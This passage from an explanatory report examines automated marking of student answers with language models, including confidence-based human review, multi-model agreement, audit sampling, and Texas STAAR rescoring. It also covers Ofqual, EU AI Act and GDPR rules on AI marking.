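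Four people also marked the answers, although one marked only two of the five assignments. Their most frequent mark served as the reference, and in a tie, any of the tied marks counted as right. Korthals and colleagues used the first assignment to choose a threshold of 0.7 and kept it for the other four. They then simulated the review by replacing each low-confidence mark with one from a randomly chosen marker.

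Pooling all three models' runs gave the best results. The table compares this ensemble's fully automated grades with its grades after review. Grades are out of 10, and each student's target range runs from the lowest to the highest grade the student would have received from the human marks. "Largest error" is the furthest that any student's grade fell outside that range.

| Assignment | In range, automated | In range, reviewed | Largest error, automated | Largest error, reviewed | Marking time saved |
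|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 55–58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 44–50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 26–29% |
| 5 (exam) | 48% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45–46% |

Human review helped most the students whom the models had marked least accurately. On assignment 4, the ensemble alone would have put one student's mark 3.2 points outside the target range. With review, no student's mark was more than 0.4 points outside it. On individual answers, the reviewed marks were right about 93% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for the human markers.

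That comparison favours both the markers and the reviewed marks, because the markers' own marks determined the reference and replaced the doubtful automated ones. A marker from outside the study might have agreed less with that reference.

The abstract gives time savings of 40% to 90%, but the ensemble saved 26% to 58% on the four test assignments. The highest savings come from the first assignment, on which the researchers tuned the thresholds, and from single models. On the test assignments, gpt-oss-20b alone would have saved 78% to 87% of the time because it sent fewer of its errors for review than the ensemble did, but some grades would still have been up to 1.4 points outside the target range.

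The threshold of 0.7 suited the ensemble because it is just above two-thirds. If two models always give one mark and the third always gives another, the most common mark has a share of about 0.67, so the rule sends the answer to a person. A single model on its own can give the same wrong mark 20 times and pass the threshold. Running each of the three models once might achieve much of the same effect with a twentieth of the computing, though Korthals and colleagues did not test this.

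The researchers also tried to make the runs differ by shuffling the rubric, telling the model to be strict or lenient, and translating the prompt into other languages. None of these improved accuracy, and translation reduced it. Rewriting a rubric could help much more. On one question, an earlier rubric required students to mention division by zero "explicitly", and GPT-4o marked 45% of the answers wrongly. After the researchers reworded the rubric to accept any explanation that one cannot divide by zero, the newer models marked 14% wrongly. The change of models may account for some of the improvement, but a teacher who finds many doubtful marks on one question should check its rubric before marking all the answers by hand.

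In a later analysis, the researchers used GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a model for writing code. They suggest that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary. That may be true for courses like theirs, but 46 students on one course are too few to confirm it. Confidence also separated right from wrong marks less clearly for each model alone than for the three combined, so a better model may make fewer errors without making the remaining ones easier to find.

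### When several models must agree

A stricter rule is to accept a mark only if several models agree on it. Netresearch summarises a conference paper in which its researchers tested eight models on 1,056 answers to nine questions about Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. When all eight had to agree, the accepted marks matched the human ones 97.8% of the time and covered 61.0% of the answers. A looser rule, which accepted marks with high confidence, reached 94.0% agreement and covered 80.0% of the answers.

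The next table applies these figures to 1,000 answers and also includes two results on science answers from the 2013 collection. Zhao and Li found that three models disagreed on whether 155 of 996 answers were correct, and that all three were wrong on 89. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues described earlier, ten runs of one model agreed on 86% of answers, and 19% of the marks they agreed on were wrong.

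| Rule for accepting a mark | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one model agree (science) | 860 | 163 | 140 |
| Three models agree (science) | 844 | 89 | 156 |
| High confidence (Git) | 800 | 48 | 200 |
| Eight models agree (Git) | 610 | 13 | 390 |

The science and Git results can't be compared directly, because the answers and models differ. In the Git study, the stricter rule sends 190 more answers to people and prevents about 35 wrong marks, or one for every five or six extra answers checked. That may be worthwhile for a final examination but not for weekly homework.

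The figure of 13 wrong marks is also uncertain. In the study, about 14 of 644 accepted marks differed from the human ones. That result is consistent with an error rate of 1.3% to 3.6%, or 8 to 22 wrong marks among 610. The true uncertainty is larger because the study used only nine questions, and another question might have been much harder. Netresearch adds that rewording the prompt can shift the balance between wrongly passing and wrongly failing students.

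Agreement between models is most useful when they make different mistakes. In the study by Zhao and Li, GPT misclassified 154 answers, and the other two models made the same mistake on 89 of them. Requiring all three to agree would therefore miss 58% of GPT's errors. Models can also be similarly strict. The 18 models that Jukiewicz tested on Python answers agreed far better with one another than with the teachers, so their agreement was poor evidence that a teacher would have given the same mark.

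### Which answers are hard for models

One reason for shared errors is that different models find the same answers difficult. Cong and colleagues measured this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. Here the models take the place of the students, and each answer to be marked takes the place of a question. The probability that model *i* marks answer *j* correctly is

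$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j + u_{iq})}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's marking ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the answer, and $u_{iq}$ adjusts for how well that model does on that particular question. If this adjustment is zero, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of marking an answer of difficulty 1 correctly, but only a 12% chance with an answer of difficulty 3.

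The researchers applied this to 17 open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, which gave each SciEntsBank and Beetle answer one of five labels. They split the models into two halves and used each half to estimate the difficulty of every answer. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.79, so difficulty depends largely on the answer rather than on which model grades it, at least among small models like these.

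On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, the accuracy of five models that the paper compares ranged from 2% to 17%. These figures are low partly because the researchers used the models' own errors to identify the hardest answers. As difficulty rose, the models increasingly labelled correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers as partially correct, while they often labelled difficult partially correct answers as correct. Several models can therefore agree on "partially correct" because they all default to that label when an answer is unclear. A school that uses an agreement rule should be especially careful with marks in the middle of the scale.

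Answers that were hard to grade tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer and less like other students' answers, but these links were weak. Length made almost no difference. The strongest link, a correlation of −0.30 between difficulty and how far the reference answer implied the student's, explains only about 9% of the variation in difficulty. A program that sent only unusual answers to people would miss many of the hard ones.

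A teacher can also have a person check only some of the criteria for each answer, rather than the whole answer. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six open-weight models with teaching assistants on 92 class diagrams, which show the parts of a planned program and how they connect, using a rubric of 40 criteria. The models matched the assistants on 97.5% of decisions about whether a class was present, but on only 55% to 60% for three criteria about a class introduced late in the exam question. The paper proposes that people check the kinds of criteria that cause most errors while the program marks the simple ones. This could save a lot of time, but the models would have trouble with different criteria on a new exam, and staff would have to mark a sample by hand to find them.

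### Checking the accepted marks

The main weakness of selective review is that nobody checks confident errors. If a grader confidently rejects an unusual but valid method, every student who uses that method loses marks and nobody reviews their answers. Reducing errors among doubtful answers does not correct these confident errors.

Student appeals can catch some of these errors, but mainly those that lower students' marks. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Li and colleagues of an automated grader for short-answer questions about reading code. Students were less likely to think the grader had made a mistake when it marked their work correct, and marking wrong answers as correct harmed their learning.

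Staff therefore need to mark a random sample of the accepted answers as well, preferably without seeing the automated marks. If they check *n* answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. If they check 100 of the 610 accepted answers in the Git example and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 18 answers. If 13 of the 610 marks are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

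Checking 100 more answers raises the number marked by people from 390 to 490, so the saving falls from 61% to 51%. If a course keeps the same questions, prompt and model, staff can check fewer answers each term by combining samples from several terms. The sample should include answers to every question, because the average error can be low even when the grader marks one question badly.

### Whether markers correct or follow suggested marks

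Selective review also assumes that reviewers correct the wrong marks sent to them. They may do so less reliably if they see the automated grader's mark first, because a plausible mark with a fluent explanation is easy to accept.

A person reviewing a model's marks might have many to correct. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini separately marked each of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question at an American university. For solution quality, the two assistants chose the same rubric item 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, the assistants agreed on 93% of answers, but the model agreed with either of them on only 33%. It often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious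 than the assistants did.

Because everyone marked separately, the study doesn't show whether the assistants would have corrected the model's severe marks or followed them. The SURE study doesn't show this either, since its markers never saw an automated mark. Mahinpei and colleagues leave to future work how assistants accept, change or reject a model's suggestions.

Thirteen other assistants ranked written feedback from different sources without knowing who had written it. When both human assistants had commented on an answer, the model's feedback came first in 28 of 81 rankings, slightly more often than the graduates' (25). When neither had commented, the 13 preferred to write their own feedback in 60 of 112 rankings, often because the model's was too long for work that was already correct. So assistants don't accept everything a model writes, but it is easier to reject wordy feedback than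 to notice a wrong mark.

Teachers interviewed for *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) also said they checked and revised the program's output. They valued its speed only if the feedback matched what they expected of their students. Otherwise, one mathematics teacher said, "I have to re-do it anyway".

In the example based on gpt-oss-20b, people received 400 of 1,000 answers, and the model's marks on 236 of those were wrong. If the markers correct all 236, 60 wrong marks remain, all among the 600 answers that people did not check. If showing markers the model's mark halved the time they spend on each answer but led them to accept a quarter of its wrong marks, the time saved would rise from 60% to 80%, and the number of wrong marks would rise from 60 to 119.

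The suggestions are also least accurate on these answers, because the program selected them as doubtful. In this example, more than half of the suggestions are wrong. It is safer to hide the automated mark until the marker has entered their own. This takes as long as ordinary marking, but the time savings in the SURE study are already based on that assumption.

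## Automated marking in use and the rules that govern it

Texas uses selective review on a far larger scale than any of the experiments above. Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has marked most written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests, and sent the rest to human markers. The marks affect students' course choices and schools' official ratings.

### Short answers in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 6.5 million short answers and 3.2 million essays from reading and writing tests. Its methods and results come from Cambium, the company that supplies the marking engine. The human markers used for comparison did not see the engine's marks. Of the 16 short questions, eight ask students to rewrite one or more sentences for one point, and the other eight ask about a passage for two points.

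Each question has its own pair of models, whose outputs the engine combines. The models use measures of spelling, grammar and sentence variety as well as features of meaning. Developers first train them on answers from an earlier trial of the question. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state gathered 3,000 training answers, each of which people had scored in two rounds. After the test, Cambium retrains the models on some of that year's answers and marks everything again, which protects against drift between the trial answers and current students' writing.

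In spring 2024, people marked 27.8% of the short answers. The engine sent them 16.3% because its confidence was low and 1.6% because the answer was unusual, for example in its vocabulary. The other 9.8% were a random sample. The human mark replaced the engine's each time. People also mark every answer in the Spanish version of the tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

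The table gives rates of exact agreement, averaged over the eight questions of each kind.

| | One-point questions | Two-point questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample: engine and marker | 95.7% | 78.5% |
| Random sample: two markers | 93.9% | 75.8% |
| Low confidence: engine and marker | 84.7% | 60.4% |
| Low confidence: two markers | 88.5% | 69.4% |

On the random sample, the engine agreed with human markers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. On the low-confidence answers, it did clearly worse than a second human marker, so the confidence values did identify answers that needed a person. Still, these figures imply that a person would have given a different mark to roughly one in six of the two-point answers that the engine marked alone.

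The comparison favours the engine in two ways. When two markers disagreed, an expert settled the mark, so the engine was compared with a less noisy mark than a single marker would give. The random sample also includes the answers used to retrain and tune the engine, which make up as much as 29% of it. On answers kept out of training, the engine matched the human mark on 77.0% of responses to one tenth-grade question, while two markers matched each other on 84.1%. This gap of 7.1 percentage points is wider than Cambium allows. On the full random sample, the gap is 4.6 points, which is within the limit. Cambium's statement that every question met its criteria refers to the full sample.

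On two-point questions, the engine's exact agreement with human markers was between 78.1% and 78.8% for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families and students still learning English. Its average marks were also close to the markers' for every group, so they show no sign that it marked any group more harshly.

### Zero marks on essays

Public criticism in Texas has focused on essays. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, points out that about 8 in 10 written answers in the English II test got zero in autumn 2023, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the marking. State officials replied that many students who sit the autumn test are retaking it after a poor result. In spring 2024, 36% of students across the state and 48% of fifth graders got zero on their essay, according to figures given to Austin school trustees and reported in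 The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* (2024).

The state had also changed the essay questions and their rubric before it introduced the engine, according to a Texas Education Agency presentation. An essay that gets zero for its ideas now automatically gets zero for language too. A state spokesperson quoted by NBC DFW attributed the increase in zeros to the rubric.

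Comparing marks for the same essays gives better evidence than comparing marks between years. In the 2024 random sample of fifth-grade essays, human markers gave an average of 1.73 out of 6 for ideas and 1.27 out of 4 for language. The engine gave 1.75 and 1.33. Human marking would therefore have produced similarly low averages.

However, this comparison leaves out essays that got zero under fixed rules. For example, the engine gives zero to essays that have eight words or fewer or that mostly copy the passage or question. In 2024, about 10% of essays and 2% of short answers got zero under such rules and were not sent to a person. Most of these zeros were probably deserved, but the agreement figures can't be used to check that.

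### What rescoring can show

A school district or parent in Texas can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that each request costs $50 unless the score changes, and that rescoring cannot lower a score. By late July 2025, about 21,600 tests had been sent for rescoring, and the scores of 28% had changed.

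Requests then tripled, Menchaca reported in the Texas Tribune (*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026). A summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), gives 64,489 requests in spring 2026, of which more than 13,300, or about 21%, led to higher scores. It also gives only 2,758 requests for spring 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Dallas's statement that it alone submitted more than 4,600 answers that year.

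Neither 21% nor 28% is the engine's error rate, because districts choose the answers that seem most likely to gain marks and the state ignores any second mark that is lower. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the markers gave different marks for ideas to 46% of essays, and neither was consistently higher. Even if the state had re-marked essays at random and kept only the increases, at least a fifth would have gained marks.

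State officials point out that the improved scores are a tiny share of more than 3 million reading tests. That share isn't an error rate either, because nobody re-marked most of the other tests. Districts criticised computer scoring when they challenged the state's ratings, but a Texas court rejected the challenge in July 2025. The court noted that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which of them was right.

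Of the scores raised on appeal in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people 42%. People mark only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were raised at a higher rate than the engine's. The engine sends them the borderline answers, so the higher rate doesn't mean that they mark less accurately. It does suggest that replacing the engine with people would not end successful appeals.

The 2025 third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted also gained. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the markers differed by more than one point on ideas in only 7% of third-grade essays. Districts could have produced some of the rise by choosing carefully which tests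 to submit, but they presumably did the same in other grades, where the gains were much smaller. A problem with that year's question or its model seems more likely. The state could check this by publishing the random-sample results for the question.

One Dallas high school submitted 59 tests for rescoring, and seven students moved from failing to passing. But access to rescoring depends partly on money. The school's principal doubted that many parents there would risk $50 on a rescore, while the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the Arlington district spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 tests.

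### Faults that averages miss

In Massachusetts in 2025, a technical fault gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's MCAS tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. A teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July and reported them. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a local administrator thought it deserved 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, re-marked the affected essays, and the matter was settled by early August. The state scores essays separately from the short answers in the same tests.

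The fault affected about 0.2% of essays, so it could have lowered exact agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. No acceptance threshold would detect so small a change. A random check of one essay in ten, as in Texas, would have included about 140 of the faulty ones, but only someone who looked at the largest disagreements would have spotted them. Trials rarely reveal such faults, because researchers usually test a grader on a few thousand answers under stable conditions. Complaints can reveal them, but mainly when the mark is too low.

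Some STAAR questions ask students to type a number, word or phrase. Programs simpler than the scoring engine mark these answers, and they make mistakes too. The Texas Tribune reports that subject experts reviewed such answers in more than 1.6 million exams and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, or 1.7%. A state spokesperson gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". This review did not depend on anyone complaining, so 1.7% is closer to a true error rate than the rescoring figures are. That figure still leaves out wrong answers that got credit, because the state does not lower scores after a review.

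PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, automates the marking of short answers more cautiously. Its program reuses the marks that people have consistently given to identical earlier answers, and people mark the rest. This works well for common one-word replies but saves little work on explanations, which students rarely word in exactly the same way.

### Scarce markers and vendors' claims

The main argument for automated marking is that there are too few people to do the work. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year with automated marking. The state estimates that using only human markers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. It had just redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many written questions. Without automated marking, Texas might have asked fewer written questions instead of hiring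 more markers, and the loss to students from that has to be weighed against the errors automated marking makes.

England's examinations need even more people. The then head of Ofqual, the examinations regulator, said that 70,000 markers handled 15 million scripts in one year, according to Schools Week.

Supporters also argue that programs are more consistent. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from a body that promotes assessment technology, points out that human markers get tired and their standards drift. It cites a project with more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. The association does not name the project, so this is only a claim. The figure also means little without the marking scale, since the Texas engine reached 96% on one-point questions and 78% on two-point questions. It also matters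 whether the 91% includes the low-confidence answers the system sent to people.

In New Jersey, people have checked far fewer essays than in Texas. According to a state spokesperson cited in the newsletter ClassCloud, machines alone scored about 90% of essays in the previous year's state tests.

### The rule in England

In Texas, the engine is the only marker of about 72% of answers, which would not be allowed for school qualifications in England. Ofqual (2024) states that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. It also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition behind the rule, which defines an assessor as "a person".

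Ofqual does not count computer marking as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the program can't adapt beyond them. Unit tests written by a teacher would probably not count as AI either, though Ofqual does not discuss them.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. In its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual says the regulatory approach "remains the same". Examination boards may still use AI to check human marking or support it in other ways.

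*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper published by the regulator, explains what evidence might change this position. It finds no general case for the validity of AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, so each use would need evidence from the same qualification, with similar students and questions. This requirement favours examinations that set similar tasks every year, because the cost of gathering the evidence can be spread over many sittings. Williamson also warns of effects that agreement figures would not measure, such as students learning to write for the program and experts losing their skill because they mark less.

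### European and data-protection law

The European Union's AI Act allows automated marking but classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Schools and universities that use them have to assign competent people to do so. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so institutions should check the date in the current text of the Act.

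Data-protection law already applies to automated marking. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but they must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Failing a final examination could well count as a significant effect, but a weekly homework mark probably would not.

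Having a teacher sign off on an automated mark may not be enough to avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025, but still treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

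### Appeals and the value of a human check

British universities mark their own degrees, so Ofqual's ban does not cover them, but they may still have a legal reason for caution. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that the student complaints body, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, can't overrule academic judgement. This protects universities only if an expert has formed a view of the work. If a student argues that a program decided the mark, the adjudicator can investigate, because who decided it is a question of fact. The argument is plausible, but it is Wonkhe's analysis, not a ruling.

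The usual answer is to have an academic check each automated mark and sign it off. Wonkhe describes a randomised experiment that suggests such checks may leave some students with marks that are too low. Researchers gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and told them that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI left a gap from the right mark that was 22% larger than the gap left by those who thought it came from a colleague. When the mark was too high, the two groups corrected it equally well. The experiment used a single piece of work and compared only the two labels, so it doesn't measure how much seeing any mark influences a teacher. It is still direct evidence on a question that the studies of selective review left open, and severe graders are common enough for the result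 to matter.

Careful checking also removes much of the benefit of automated marking. The Ofqual working paper points out that there is no gain in efficiency if a person properly reviews every answer.

The current head of Ofqual told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A human marker can point to the part of the rubric that an answer failed to meet. A prompted model can write a similar explanation, but it may not be the actual basis for the mark. For example, some graders listed partial credit and then gave zero.

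Teachers' objections in Texas are mainly about trust. After two years in which more than a third of Dallas's rescored tests gained marks, the head of the city's schools called the results "a pattern". ATPE, a Texas teachers' association, asks for more transparency and safeguards in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*. The rescoring figures alone can't justify the distrust, for the reasons above, but publishing the random-check results for each question every year would address much of it.

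Wonkhe reports that students surveyed about AI marking tend to oppose it strongly, but says such surveys are too crude. The questions rarely specify what kind of work the program would mark, whether a person would be involved, or what the university would do with the time saved. A student might accept an instant automated mark on a practice exercise but object to one that decides a degree.
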